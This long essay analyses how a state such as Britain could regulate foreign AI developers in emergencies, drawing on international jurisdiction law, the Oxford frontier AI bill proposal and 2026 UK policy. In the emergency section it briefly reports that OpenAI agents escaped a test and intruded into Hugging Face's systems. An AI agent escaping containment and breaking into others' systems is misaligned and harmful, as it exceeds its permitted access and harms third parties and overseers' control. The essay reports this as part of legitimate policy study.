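# Regulating foreign AI developers directly: extraterritorial law as an emergency backstop

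## What it means for a state to regulate AI outside its borders

Extraterritorial regulation is law that one state applies to people, companies or conduct outside its territory. States have long used it against price-fixing cartels, bribery and terrorism. Artificial intelligence raises the same problem, because a model trained in one country can reach users, or do damage, in many others. Governments mostly influence foreign AI indirectly, by setting conditions for selling in their markets, agreeing on technical standards or signing agreements with each other. Direct extraterritorial control is a blunter method, in which a government orders a foreign developer to do something or to stop. Under a proposal from Oxford, Britain would keep that power as a backstop for when the ordinary means have failed or are too slow.

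Suppose a company in country A trains a model that can plan attacks on electricity grids. Engineers in country B try an early version and find that it works against B's grid. The company intends to release the model next week, and the government of A sees no reason to interfere. B wants to stop the release. B is the regulating state, which makes the rule or gives the order. A is the host state, where the developer, its staff or its computers are.

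### Making a rule and making it stick

Lawyers divide a state's jurisdiction, or authority, into three parts. Transnational Litigation Blog's *A Primer on Extraterritoriality* defines them using the Restatement (Fourth), an American summary of foreign relations law. Jurisdiction to prescribe is the authority to make law for people, property or conduct. Jurisdiction to adjudicate is the authority to apply that law, generally through courts. Jurisdiction to enforce is the authority to compel compliance, generally through the police.

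B's parliament can prescribe a rule, such as an act that forbids anyone, anywhere, to release a model capable of disabling B's grid. A court in B can then adjudicate by hearing the regulator's case, finding the company in breach and ordering it to withdraw the model. Without A's consent, however, B may not enforce the order by entering a data centre in A and switching the machines off. The Permanent Court of International Justice stated this rule in 1927, and Kamminga describes it as uncontroversial in *Extraterritoriality* (2020). International law restricts prescribing much less, so B's act may be lawful and still have no effect. Ryngaert writes in *International jurisdiction law* that such rules may remain "dead-letter" without help from other states.

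States have broken the rule on enforcement, which protects the host state's sovereignty more reliably than it protects the person a foreign government wants. Israel captured Adolf Eichmann, an organiser of the Holocaust, in Argentina and took him to Israel for trial. In 1960 the UN Security Council asked Israel to make reparation, but the trial went ahead. The UN's International Law Commission used the Council's request as an example in its 2006 survey of the subject. In 1992 the US Supreme Court likewise allowed the trial of a man whom American agents had abducted from Mexico.

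B cannot easily avoid the rule by acting remotely, either. Ryngaert finds little official practice of police hacking into computers abroad, even to collect evidence, and thinks such intrusions are probably unlawful. B's case for shutting down a model would be weaker still, because that interferes with A more than copying files does. The law is less settled when a government orders a company within its reach to produce data that the company stores abroad. Several Western states issue such orders or plan to, but the limits on them have not been defined.

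### Grounds for making rules about conduct abroad

A state needs a genuine connection to whatever it regulates. Four kinds of connection matter most for AI:

- Territory: a state may make rules for what happens inside its borders, including a foreign company's sale of a service there.
- Nationality: a state may make rules for its own citizens and companies wherever they act, so B could forbid a B citizen on the developer's staff to work on the model.
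- Effects: a state may make rules for conduct abroad that has substantial effects on its territory. Competition authorities use this ground against foreign cartels, and its exact limits are in dispute.
- Protection of the state: a state may make rules for foreigners' conduct abroad that threatens its security or basic functions, with espionage and counterfeiting as the standard cases.

Two further grounds, the nationality of the victim and the universal gravity of crimes such as genocide, belong mainly to criminal law.

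The protective ground suits B well because B can act before any damage reaches its territory. According to Ryngaert, most observers would also extend it beyond crimes to administrative rules about national security. Its weakness is that international law hardly limits what a state may call a threat. China's 2020 national security law for Hong Kong applies to offences that non-residents commit from outside the territory, and a literal reading covers foreigners who criticise Chinese policy there. The ground B would use against a model that attacks power grids is therefore also available to a government that objects to a chatbot discussing its leaders.

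Scholars disagree about how far a recognised ground for jurisdiction makes a rule lawful. Ryngaert considers such a rule presumptively valid, whereas Kamminga finds it "far too simplistic" to treat any such rule as automatically lawful. On either view, A keeps its own authority over the company, and customary international law does not rank competing claims. The developer may therefore face two lawful but contradictory orders, and it will usually obey the government that can enforce its order.

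### What cooperation consists of

B's ordinary way across the border is to ask A for help, and the help can take several forms.

Recognition of judgments is when a court in A gives B's judgment local force, so officials in A can collect the money or enforce the order against the company. This works better for private debts than for a government's fines. In *Banco Brasileiro v. Doe* (1975), the New York Court of Appeals called it "an old chestnut" that one state does not enforce another's revenue laws, and traced the idea to an analogy with foreign penal laws. A fine from an AI regulator looks more like a penalty than a debt. Courts may also refuse to recognize a judgment when they think the foreign court claimed too much jurisdiction.

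Under mutual legal assistance, A's police or prosecutors gather evidence for B, for example by seizing a server or questioning an engineer. The Budapest Convention, a treaty on cybercrime, has a round-the-clock network for urgent requests. Just Security's *Grok Showed the World What Ungoverned AI Looks Like* points out that only parties to the convention can use it, and only for particular kinds of police cooperation. Releasing a dangerous model may also not be a crime in A.

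That gap also obstructs extradition, which means handing over a suspect to another country for trial. States commonly require the act to be a crime in both countries, and some constitutions forbid surrendering nationals. Even if extradition succeeds, the model may keep running.

In joint testing, a newer approach, government institutes examine a model together or share their findings, so that A can check B's fears against its own results. Testing does not itself stop anything, and it often depends on the developer's goodwill. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) traces the American arrangements to voluntary agreements that Anthropic and OpenAI made with the US government's AI institute in August 2024, and that Microsoft, Google and xAI had joined by May 2026. Voluntary agreements can influence developers at home. For example, OpenAI delayed its GPT-5.6 model in June 2026 at the US government's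 request, though under protest. A foreign government with no comparable relationship could not count on a developer to comply with such a request.

A can help most by having its own regulator act on B's request, because the company, its computers and the police are all in A. The regulator needs a legal power to stop the model. Perez surveyed forty AI governance instruments across the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam, and found binding stopping requirements in only seven. The US Congress has enacted no federal regime for halting AI systems, and an executive order of June 2026 expressly does not authorise mandatory approval of new models before release. A host state that is willing to help may therefore have to use laws that its legislature wrote for other purposes.

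States may also be unwilling to cooperate. Chatham House (2026), a London policy institute, judges that the United States and China both put national advantage before cooperation. The United States can regulate its companies at home, so it gains little from binding them by international agreement. China, in Chatham House's account, cannot accept inspections that would give outsiders access to confidential model weights, the numerical parameters of a trained model. These are reasons to expect few treaties, but they apply less to a single request in a crisis, when A might also fear for its own grid.

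Just Security proposes that national AI safety institutes exchange incident data within 24 to 48 hours when a harm crosses borders, and that notification agreements oblige regulators elsewhere to respond "within their domestic capabilities". That qualification makes such an agreement easier to sign, but it also leaves the gap that Perez found, because a regulator with no power to stop a model could meet its obligation and leave the model running.

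### What a state can use instead

If A will not help, B has to rely on leverage, meaning its control over things the company needs. There are five main kinds.

| What the developer needs | What the regulating state can do | When it has little force |
|---|---|---|
| Assets | Seize money, offices or servers on its territory | The developer keeps nothing there |
| Staff | Question, fine or arrest people who live there or pass through | The people who matter stay away |
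| Customers | Forbid its residents and firms to use or pay for the model | The developer earns little from them |
| Suppliers | Forbid its firms to provide chips, cloud computing, payments or app-store listings | The developer can buy elsewhere |
| Permission to sell | Admit only developers that obey its rules | The market is small |

Each of these lets B act on its own territory or on its own companies, so leverage can work where enforcement abroad would be illegal. The American Society of International Law's guidance on jurisdiction defines enforcement as the ability to "induce or compel" compliance, and leverage mostly induces. A large market helps a great deal. The EU required companies around the world to follow its data protection rules to get access to its market, and Ryngaert credits the EU with setting the global standard. A country with few customers and no important suppliers cannot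 do the same.

Host states also resist extraterritorial laws. In 1982 the United States barred non-American firms from exporting oil and gas equipment to the Soviet Union, and in 1996 it passed a law to penalise foreign firms that dealt in property Cuba had expropriated. Affected governments protested and adopted blocking statutes, which forbid people to comply with another state's extraterritorial rules. The United States eventually suspended enforcement, as Kamminga recounts.

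Leverage is also limited because a company can choose to bear the pressure, and this matters more for AI than for oil equipment. If the developer in A gives up its customers in B, B's residents lose access to the model, but an attacker in a third country can still use it against B's grid. Closing a market protects people from harm that arrives through it, such as bad advice from a chatbot, but does much less against harm that someone else sends across the border. Even a developer that complies fully cannot recall copies of an open-weight model, whose weights it has published for anyone with enough computing power to run.

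### What counts as an emergency

For this kind of power, an emergency exists when severe harm is likely, there is little time to prevent it, and the host state is taking no effective action.

Legislators have already tried to put numbers on severity. California's SB 53, a law on the most capable AI models, sets the threshold at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or property damage above $1 billion. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, object that such thresholds miss moderate but real harm, such as a security breach that affects 10,000 users. This is a good objection when the threshold triggers a reporting duty, since a false alarm leads only to some paperwork. But a high threshold seems right for orders to companies in other countries, because these can cause diplomatic disputes.

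It is harder to say whether B must wait until people are hurt. Gomez and colleagues would escalate earlier if three conditions all hold: the window for intervention is narrow, severe and irreversible harm is likely without action, and no single actor can see both the path to the harm and the harm itself. They would escalate immediately over help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, theft of model weights, or a developer's loss of control. They borrow this logic from the World Health Organization's rules, which require a state to notify the WHO of even a single case of smallpox. Their framework is for deciding when countries should coordinate, which is a milder step than commanding a foreign company, so an emergency power would need at least as much evidence.

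That evidence will often be limited. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act early may entrench measures that do not work, while those that wait for conclusive data may leave people exposed. Several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices make biological weapons. B would be acting under similar uncertainty, with less access to the model than its developer has.

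"Little time" means days or a few weeks. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) lists the reporting deadlines in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which gives developers two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and five to report a serious cybersecurity breach. Extradition and the recognition of judgments usually take months or years. Sometimes a government would not know whom to contact. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion without knowing its source, and according to Perez, OpenAI needed four days to trace it to its own agents. Slow harms fall outside the definition, however serious, because a state has time to address them through ordinary legislation. For example, Gomez and colleagues cite OpenAI's figure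 that roughly 500,000 weekly ChatGPT users show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts.

The host state may fail to act because it is unwilling, lacks the legal power or does not know about the danger. Action is effective if it reduces the danger in time, even if A chooses a different remedy from the one B wanted. If A tests the model carefully and concludes that B is wrong, B would be overriding A's judgement of the evidence as well as its borders if it acted anyway, and no definition removes that difficulty.

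Governments tried to control AI systems, companies or people abroad several times in 2025 and 2026, and not always in emergencies. Comparing those attempts requires four facts: what the state ordered, what leverage it had to enforce the order, how long the order took to have effect, and whose cooperation it needed. An order has effect when something changes in practice, such as a model going offline, rather than when a regulator announces a fine. The cooperation of private companies counts too, since a cloud provider that cuts off a developer may have more effect than a friendly foreign ministry.

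## The Oxford proposal for an emergency power in British law

In late 2024 the British government was preparing a bill on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a research group at the University of Oxford, brought experts together to discuss how the bill could deal with foreign developers. Caputo, Belfield and colleagues (2024) set out the conclusions that December in *International Governance through Domestic Law in the Forthcoming UK Frontier AI Bill*. They advised Britain to rely on foreign regulators where it could, but keep a power to prevent harm directly in emergencies.

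### Direct regulation and its alternatives

The experts considered six means of regulating frontier AI internationally. Direct regulation of foreign companies involves the fewest steps, because Britain only has to write a rule and address it to the developer. In principle the rule can cover a company with no British customers. Caputo and colleagues think direct regulation is probably necessary for safe development, but they would use it sparingly because it raises hard questions about extraterritorial law. Most of their recommendations concern gentler methods.

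The "London Effect" occurs when foreign companies follow British rules everywhere because running one version of a product is cheaper than running two. This lets Britain influence conduct abroad without giving orders there. The name adapts the "Brussels Effect", the same process for EU law. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a study of British AI regulation, considers the Brussels Effect more likely because the EU's market is larger. If Britain demanded something that companies were not already doing, they might leave the British market rather than comply.

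Britain could also write a good law and hope that other governments copy it. This causes little friction, and the host state's own police and courts then enforce the rules. But copying takes years, and Britain cannot control what other parliaments adopt.

Under a system of mutual assurance, regulators and evaluators in each country would vouch for the models that companies develop there, and other countries would accept their assurances. Companies would face fewer duplicate tests, and no state would have to send inspectors abroad. But Britain would have to trust the foreign regulator, and it cannot create such a system alone.

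For open-weight models, Caputo and colleagues recommend free safety evaluations and certification. Harm from an open-weight model is hard to trace back to the company that released it, so the threat of punishment is weak. A free service gives developers a reason to cooperate, though they can still decline it.

All of these methods need time or somebody else's consent, and in an emergency Britain may have neither.

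### The argument for a backstop

The proposal starts from the claim that a British law on frontier AI must cover foreign developers, because these companies work in many countries and their models cross borders easily. This is hard to dispute, since Google DeepMind is based in London but most other leading developers are American or Chinese. A purely domestic law would not cover them.

Caputo and colleagues warn Britain against going too far in asserting its power abroad. A company might withdraw its models, and *From Turing to Tomorrow* raises the possibility that the Trump administration would treat foreign regulation of American models as overreach. Losing access looks like a more serious risk now than it did in 2024. In June 2026, American export controls forced Anthropic to temporarily suspend access to its newest models. Oxford Martin School's *Oxford researchers warn Parliament that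 the UK cannot rely on access* (2026) describes how Trager, a co-author of the 2024 report, and other researchers took the issue to Parliament.

That episode can support either side. If access is fragile, Britain has good reason not to provoke anyone. But Britain lost access without having passed any AI law, so restraint may protect access less than it seems to. In *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, Ritchie argues that a regulator would strengthen Britain's bargaining position with both companies and governments. Ritchie also doubts that access to the best models gives much protection where attack is easier than defence. For example, designing a lethal virus may be much easier than stopping one, even with an excellent model.

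Caputo and colleagues conclude that Britain should rely on "credible assurances" from foreign regulators where possible. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) had already proposed a formal system that could supply them, called jurisdictional certification. A new International AI Organization would certify states instead of companies. Each state's own regulator would apply agreed minimum standards to local developers, and the organisation would check whether the regulator was doing so. Foreign inspectors would not need to deal with the laboratories directly, which is meant to reassure states that worry about their companies' secrets.

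Participating states would enforce certification by banning imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified states. They could also refuse to export specialised chips to those states. Trager and colleagues borrow this approach from the international bodies for aviation, shipping and money laundering. They suggest requiring states to impose such bans in order to be certified, so that enforcement happens by default and states would have to act together to prevent it. Britain could then treat a certificate as a credible assurance and the loss of one as a warning.

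Nobody has set up such an organisation, and the existing arrangements are much more limited. The EU's AI Office is a natural partner for Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests frontier models. *Looking Ahead* (Thurnherr, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) found that the two bodies' mandates overlap and described four possible levels of engagement: separation, communication, coordination and collaboration. Yet even full collaboration would not give Britain an assurance from the American or Chinese government. *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards*, published by the Washington think tank CEPA, says AISI leads the field but warns that competing national standards could leave companies with a patchwork of overlapping evaluations.

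An assurance is also worth little if the regulator giving it cannot stop a release, and Perez found that the United States has no federal regime for doing so.

The final step is to keep a power to act directly when assurances fail. This follows from the earlier steps, provided the power would actually prevent harm. But a backstop assumes that there are ordinary means that usually work. Those means hardly exist yet for American and Chinese models, so Britain might have to use the emergency power before anything else. This is the weakest point in the argument, though it mainly shows how much work remains on the assurances.

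### What the clause would do

Caputo and colleagues suggest a clause that would apply the law to companies whose systems could have "substantial and foreseeable harmful effects" on Britain. This test resembles the effects principle.

Coverage depends on harm, so a company need not sell anything in Britain to fall under the law. The law could apply to a developer with no British office or customers if an attacker elsewhere might use its model against British hospitals. *Beyond Training* (2026), a study of how governments can regulate AI models in use, treats foreign providers that do not sell into a country as beyond the reach of domestic regulation. The Oxford clause would give Britain legal authority over these providers but no means of enforcing it.

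"Could" allows Britain to act before anyone is hurt, and "substantial" excludes trivial harm. "Foreseeable" is less clear because it does not specify who must foresee the harm. If only the developer's actual knowledge counted, a company could escape the power by not testing its model. It would make more sense for a court to ask what a competent developer would have expected.

A test based on harm can cover risks that the usual test, which counts the computing operations used in training, may miss. The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, points out that developers increasingly improve models in other ways, such as letting them reason for longer before answering, which such a threshold may not capture. Caputo also criticises the EU's use of the word "model", since the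 main risks may come from larger systems and agents. The Oxford clause avoids both problems by referring to "systems" and their effects, but it gives companies no threshold they can check in advance. The clause also refers to "companies", so it is unclear whether the law would cover a university or an individual who publishes an open-weight model.

The clause determines whom the law covers, but its wording does not limit it to emergencies. Leading developers cannot rule out that their models would help someone make biological weapons, so they would probably meet the test at all times. The wording would exclude only the makers of fairly harmless systems, so it would constrain the backstop less than Caputo and colleagues expect. A separate provision would have to limit orders to emergencies.

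The executive summary of the Oxford report recommends making AISI an arm's-length body, with some distance from ministers, but leaves lawmakers to decide whether a new regulator or existing ones should hold the direct powers. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* likewise proposes an independent AISI without regulatory functions. According to Ritchie, the main reason for separating the roles is that companies may share less with an institute if a regulator can use the information against them. The natural arrangement is for AISI to supply the evidence and a minister or regulator to give the order. This protects cooperation with companies but adds a step when time is short.

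The summary does not list possible orders either. Britain could demand information or a new test, forbid release to British users, or require the developer to withhold the model worldwide. It could also give orders to deployers, the companies that build a model into their own services. A state can punish deployers on its own territory without foreign help (Oxford Law Blogs, 2024). Such orders are the easiest to enforce, but they do not affect users in other countries.

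The act itself would also need to specify how much evidence an order requires, how long it lasts, whether the company can appeal before it takes effect, and when an assurance from abroad counts as having failed.

### A failed test and a silent regulator

Suppose Britain is the state at risk from the company in country A whose model can plan attacks on electricity grids. AISI tests an early version and finds that the safeguards fail, so a user with little skill can obtain a working plan to attack British equipment. The developer intends to release the model in three weeks.

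AISI sends its results to the developer and to A's regulator. The regulator replies within two days, repeats the test and gets the same result. It has the legal power to hold back the release, and it promises to do so until the developer has fixed the safeguards. This assurance is credible, so under the Oxford proposal Britain gives no order. British officials should still use the time to find out which companies in Britain have early access and which cloud providers would host the model.

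In the second week the regulator stops answering, and the developer announces that the release will go ahead in five days. The regulator may have tested a repaired version and be unable to share the results, its government may have told it to stand aside, or its staff may be overwhelmed. British officials cannot tell which, although the developer may be willing to explain if they ask.

The clause has covered this company from the beginning, because an attack on the grid would be a substantial harm and the failed test made it foreseeable. The regulator's silence affects only whether Britain can still rely on A, and the clause contains no test for that. The act could provide that an assurance lapses if the foreign regulator does not confirm it within, say, 48 hours of a written request. This would sometimes be unfair to a regulator that is merely slow, but without a deadline, British officials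 might still be debating what the silence means on the day of the release.

Suppose Britain now gives two orders. The first forbids the developer to release the model anywhere until AISI has tested it again. The second forbids companies in Britain to host the model, sell it or connect their services to it. A developer with a large London office and many British customers might comply with the first order within a day or two, at least for Britain. A developer with nothing in Britain could ignore it. The second order would work quickly, because everyone it binds is in Britain, but it would not stop an attacker in a third country from using the model.

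The power therefore works best against companies with a lot to lose in Britain, but those companies are also the most likely to have delayed the release when AISI first called, without any order. The power adds most when a developer has only some British business and would prefer to take the risk.

### British law in late 2026

The bill the Oxford group wrote about never came. Labour's 2024 manifesto had promised binding rules for the few companies that develop the most powerful models. In early 2025 Caputo still expected a frontier AI bill that year. According to HSF Kramer, a law firm that tracks AI legislation, existing regulators apply five general principles from a 2023 policy paper, and limited rules for developers of the most powerful models remain a future possibility. AISI depends on voluntary cooperation. As Ritchie points out, it cannot compel a company to submit a model and has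 no power to act if a test reveals a serious danger.

In September 2026 the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, a private member's bill drafted by the campaign group ControlAI. It would ban the development of AI systems able to overpower or evade the British state. Private member's bills very rarely become law, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons, and the government declined to support this one. *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports that ministers did not consider a ban the right approach but were "exploring" narrower measures on national security.

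ControlAI's draft *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* would let the Home Secretary give an emergency direction to anyone who develops or operates an AI system with certain dangerous skills, such as hacking or manipulating people. The Home Secretary would have to reasonably believe that the skill had reached, or was approaching, a level that posed a material risk to British security, and that the direction was necessary. The direction could require the developer to stop an activity or stop using particular equipment, even if the developer had broken no rule. It would have to give reasons and could last up to six months, with renewals. Disobeying it could lead to two years in prison.

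The draft has little foreign reach, however. A person commits an offence only if a substantial part of the technical, computational, operational or organisational work takes place in the United Kingdom. An American parent company that directs research at a London laboratory could therefore be liable, but not a company that does all its work abroad. The section on emergency directions has no territorial limit, so the Home Secretary could apparently address one to a company in California. But the penalty for ignoring it depends on an offence, and work done wholly abroad is not an offence, so the direction would be almost unenforceable in practice.

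ControlAI's draft relies on diplomacy and preparation to deal with dangers abroad. Ministers would have to seek an international ban, convene or co-convene at least one international ministerial meeting on the subject every six months, and write plans for a superintelligent system developed in another country. The draft provides the procedure that the Oxford clause lacks, but only for a problem inside Britain.

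The government came closer to the Oxford idea in October. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, reported that it had proposed an addition to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill covering AI companies anywhere in the world. According to Smith, the government would have very broad discretion to inspect these companies and test their platforms. Those powers could help Britain discover a danger but would not by themselves stop it. In November, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) listed ten gaps in Britain's safeguards, including the lack of statutory powers to get access to models and the lack of a power to stop them.

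By December ministers were arguing against a dedicated AI law. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the government would first seek common safeguards through its G20 presidency in 2027. On 6 December the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected mandatory independent testing in a BBC interview. He argued that frontier development was concentrated in the United States and China (Business Quarter, *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing*, 2026). He also said a British law could cut the country off from the newest models (Constantin, *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*, 2026).

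This is hard to reconcile with October's request for power to test foreign companies' systems. Ministers may accept a discretionary security power but see a duty to test every model as excessive. They may also disagree with each other. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) described a government struggling to agree on how far the rules should go and which risks they should address.

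Reynolds and the Oxford group both start from the fact that most frontier developers are abroad, but draw nearly opposite conclusions. Reynolds's objection is strongest against routine testing, because it would burden a company at every release. An emergency power places little burden on a company until a government uses it, so it gives companies less reason to leave Britain. They might still object to a vague power that ministers could use at any time.

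### Whether a reserve power stays in reserve

Officials might come to use the power routinely. Everyone will know if a minister fails to act before an attack, but nobody can prove that a model the minister stopped was harmless. The first order also makes the next one easier to justify. ControlAI's draft has two weaknesses that make routine use more likely. Its emergency direction can apply when a model's skill is "approaching" a dangerous level, which may be true of every new frontier model while capabilities keep rising. The Home Secretary can also renew a direction any number of times without a vote, after reviewing it and giving Parliament a statement of reasons.

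Better drafting can address much of this. A statute could require evidence that the host state had failed to act, end each order after 30 days, and require a vote in Parliament to renew it. ControlAI's draft already obliges the Home Secretary to consider whether a less restrictive measure would be enough. Ministers also have a reason for restraint if they believe, as Reynolds does, that the country could lose access to new models because of British rules.

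Informal use of the power is harder to prevent. An official could mention it in a phone call, and the company could then delay its model "voluntarily", without an order that a court or Parliament could examine. OpenAI's delay of GPT-5.6 at the American government's request shows that companies sometimes comply under protest. An act could require ministers to report such requests to Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee, in confidence where necessary.

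The opposite worry is that nobody would take seriously a power Britain never used. A developer might assume ministers would back down, especially after hearing one warn on television about losing access to new models. Officials also might not know whom to call or what to order.

Practice would help with the second problem. ControlAI's draft would require the government to test its emergency plans at least every six months, and Britain could invite foreign regulators and developers to take part. Routine requests for information would also show companies that the regulator was paying attention. These requests could grow into everyday supervision, so the act should keep them legally separate from the power to stop a model and set a much higher threshold for using that power.

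Exercises cannot show that Britain would accept the consequences of a real order. For a country of its size, this doubt seems a more serious problem than overuse of the power. Using more AI in public services makes Britain a more valuable customer and so increases its leverage, but it also makes it more painful to lose a model that hospitals and government offices depend on. A minister who could switch those services to another supplier within days would be much more believable when ordering a foreign developer to stop.

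## Legal objections to making such a law

A developer that receives an emergency order from Britain could argue that Britain had no authority to make the underlying law. The host state could raise the same objection through its diplomats. Both would be challenging Britain's jurisdiction to prescribe, so the objection matters even if Britain never tries to enforce the law abroad. It also affects whether foreign officials cooperate, since they can easily refuse to help with a law they consider unlawful. Such objections rest partly on international law and partly on the regulating state's own constitution.

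### How the effects principle developed

The simplest objection is that British law cannot bind a foreign developer working abroad, because a state's laws bind only its own citizens and the people on its territory. France made a similar argument in 1927 and lost.

On 2 August 1926, the French steamer *Lotus* struck the Turkish collier *Boz-Kourt* on the high seas, and eight Turkish nationals died. When the *Lotus* reached Constantinople, the authorities there arrested its officer of the watch, Lieutenant Demons, and a court sentenced him to eighty days in prison and a fine. France argued that Turkey could prosecute him only if a rule of international law permitted it, while Turkey argued that it could prosecute him unless a rule forbade it.

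The Permanent Court of International Justice agreed with Turkey. It held that states may not enforce their laws abroad but have "a wide measure of discretion" in making laws, even about events in other countries. The manslaughter had also taken effect on a Turkish ship, which the court treated like Turkish territory. Demons had intended no harm, but the court found no international rule that barred prosecution for that reason. The judges split evenly, and the president's casting vote decided the case. *Dissenting Opinion by M. Loder* called it a "fundamental truth" that no national law can bind anyone outside the national territory.

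Britain could not safely rely on the broadest reading of *Lotus*, which is that states may do whatever international law does not prohibit. Serdy (2026) defends the judgment but admits that it now meets almost universal disapproval. Since 1952, treaties have also reversed its result for ships by allowing only the flag state of the accused's ship and the accused's own state to prosecute over collisions on the high seas. Modern textbooks list the grounds on which a state may regulate events abroad, so Britain would need to show that one of these grounds applies.

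Serdy argues that a narrower idea has survived, under which a state where harm occurs can have jurisdiction alongside the state where somebody caused it. In 2020 an arbitral tribunal applied similar reasoning to Italian marines on an Italian merchant ship who had shot two Indian fishermen. It found that India and Italy both had jurisdiction, but that the marines, as state officials, were immune from Indian prosecution.

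In *United States v. Aluminum Co. of America* (1945), usually called *Alcoa*, the Second Circuit had to decide whether American law could apply to conduct abroad that changed the price of aluminium, a less obvious effect than a sunken ship. Aluminum Limited, a Canadian company, had joined a cartel with French, German, Swiss and British producers. Under their 1936 agreement, members paid royalties if they produced more than their quotas, and sales to the United States counted towards those quotas. The court held that such an agreement broke American law if its members intended to affect imports and did affect them.

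The evidence of an actual effect was weak. Average imports had risen from about 15 million to 33 million pounds, but they had fallen from 15.6 to 12.6 per cent of domestic production. The court therefore shifted the burden of proof. Once the government had shown that the cartel meant to affect imports, Limited had to prove that the cartel had not affected them, because the company had better access to the facts. An AI regulator would want the same rule, since developers know much more about their models than foreign officials do. But the *Alcoa* court shifted the burden only after it had found intent, and few developers intend their models to attack anyone.

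The European Union took longer to accept effects as a ground for jurisdiction. In 1988 its highest court allowed action against foreign companies that had carried out a price-fixing agreement inside the common market. According to Competition Bulletin (2017), a lower EU court accepted the effects test in 1999, but the highest court did not recognise it until the *Intel* case in 2017. The European Commission had fined Intel, an American chipmaker, €1.06 billion for using rebates and payments to keep a rival's processors out of computers. Some of Intel's agreements were with Lenovo, a Chinese company, and covered chips for delivery in China. Intel argued that the EU had no jurisdiction over those agreements.

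The Court of Justice of the European Union, in *Intel Corporation Inc v European Commission* (2017), held that the EU could act if the conduct would foreseeably have an immediate and substantial effect there. It interpreted each word generously:

- Foreseeable: the Commission only had to consider the conduct's probable effects.
- Immediate: the conduct only had to be capable of an immediate effect. Intel wanted no Lenovo notebook with the rival's chip to be available anywhere, and that included Europe.
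- Substantial: the court considered Intel's whole strategy, so it did not matter that the Lenovo agreements covered few computers.

Intel won the appeal on other grounds, but the court rejected its objection to jurisdiction entirely. After *Intel*, a developer could not defeat a British law merely by showing that it works abroad and sells nothing in Britain. It would have to dispute the connection between its model and the harm.

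### Why the word "immediate" matters

Caputo and colleagues use two of the three *Intel* adjectives, "substantial" and "foreseeable", in the Oxford clause but leave out "immediate", which in competition law is mostly about directness. Intel relied on an earlier judgment in which a company's sales of components abroad to unrelated buyers, who then put them into other products, were too weak a link to Europe.

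Misuse of AI involves a similar gap. A developer in one country might publish a model that a criminal in another uses to cause a blackout in Britain. The developer could argue that the blackout is a direct effect of the criminal's decision and only an indirect effect of the release. On that view, the effects principle gives Britain jurisdiction over the criminal but not the developer. This argument would be weaker if a model escaped its operator's control and disabled a power station by itself, because no other person's decision would have intervened.

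Leaving out "immediate" therefore lets the Oxford clause cover misuse, but it also makes the clause broader than comparable laws. Since 1982 American law has applied to most foreign anticompetitive conduct only if the effect is "direct, substantial, and reasonably foreseeable". When Parliament extended British competition law in 2024 to agreements carried out abroad, it required a likely effect on trade that was immediate, substantial and foreseeable. Before that, Britain had resisted the effects principle for decades, and in 1980 it passed a law to protect British companies from American antitrust judgments. Other governments would notice if Britain now claimed broader jurisdiction than the United States does.

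However, customary international law does not clearly require directness. Under the Restatement (Fourth), a substantial effect is enough. Competition law needs a stricter limit because almost every business decision has some small influence on prices elsewhere. Judge Learned Hand noted in *Alcoa* that nearly any restriction on supply in Europe or South America might have repercussions in the United States. An attack on a power grid is much easier to distinguish from the ordinary side effects of trade. This answer works well for blackouts and epidemics, but less well for diffuse harms such as a gradual loss of trust in the news.

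It would be better for the law to specify how closely the conduct and the effect must be connected than to leave this to the courts. American appeals courts disagree about what makes an effect "direct". The Ninth Circuit requires it to follow as an immediate consequence, while the Second and Seventh Circuits accept a reasonably close causal link. California's SB 53 offers alternative wording. According to A&O Shearman's *Zooming in on AI*, it defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that use of a model will "materially contribute" to the specified harm. "Materially contribute" can cover a model's role in an attack that somebody else carries out, but it would exclude a model that merely repeated what the attacker could have found in a textbook.

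### Whether a risk counts as an effect

A more basic objection is that the effects principle covers conduct that has substantial effects, and an unreleased model on a company's own servers has not yet had any. Britain would therefore have to wait until the model had such effects, which would be too late for an open-weight model.

The older cases support this objection. Eight people had died before Turkey arrested Demons, and the Second Circuit assumed that an intention to affect imports was not enough without some actual effect. The *Intel* judgment is more helpful to Britain. Intel had paid to postpone the launch of certain computers in Europe, the Middle East and Africa, and the Court of Justice of the European Union considered this enough to show "at least potential effects" in Europe.

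But the court was still considering what would probably happen, and "could" in the Oxford clause covers much less likely events. Suppose AISI estimates a 2 per cent chance that a release will lead to a blackout that kills 5,000 people. That is 100 expected deaths, which would justify expensive precautions in most industries, but nobody would normally call the blackout a probable effect of the release. If foreseeability means probability, the effects principle may not cover the unlikely disasters that most concern governments.

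Criminal law can apply before any harm occurs. In 1990 the Privy Council, a British court that hears appeals from some other jurisdictions, held that English courts could try people who had conspired abroad to commit a crime in England, even if they had not yet done anything there. Those conspirators intended the crime, so a closer comparison for accidents is the UN International Law Commission's 2001 articles on preventing harm across borders. The articles cover a low probability of disaster as well as a high probability of lesser harm, which shows that international lawyers can treat a risk as serious even when it is unlikely. However, they impose duties on the state where the danger originates and do not authorise other states to regulate companies there.

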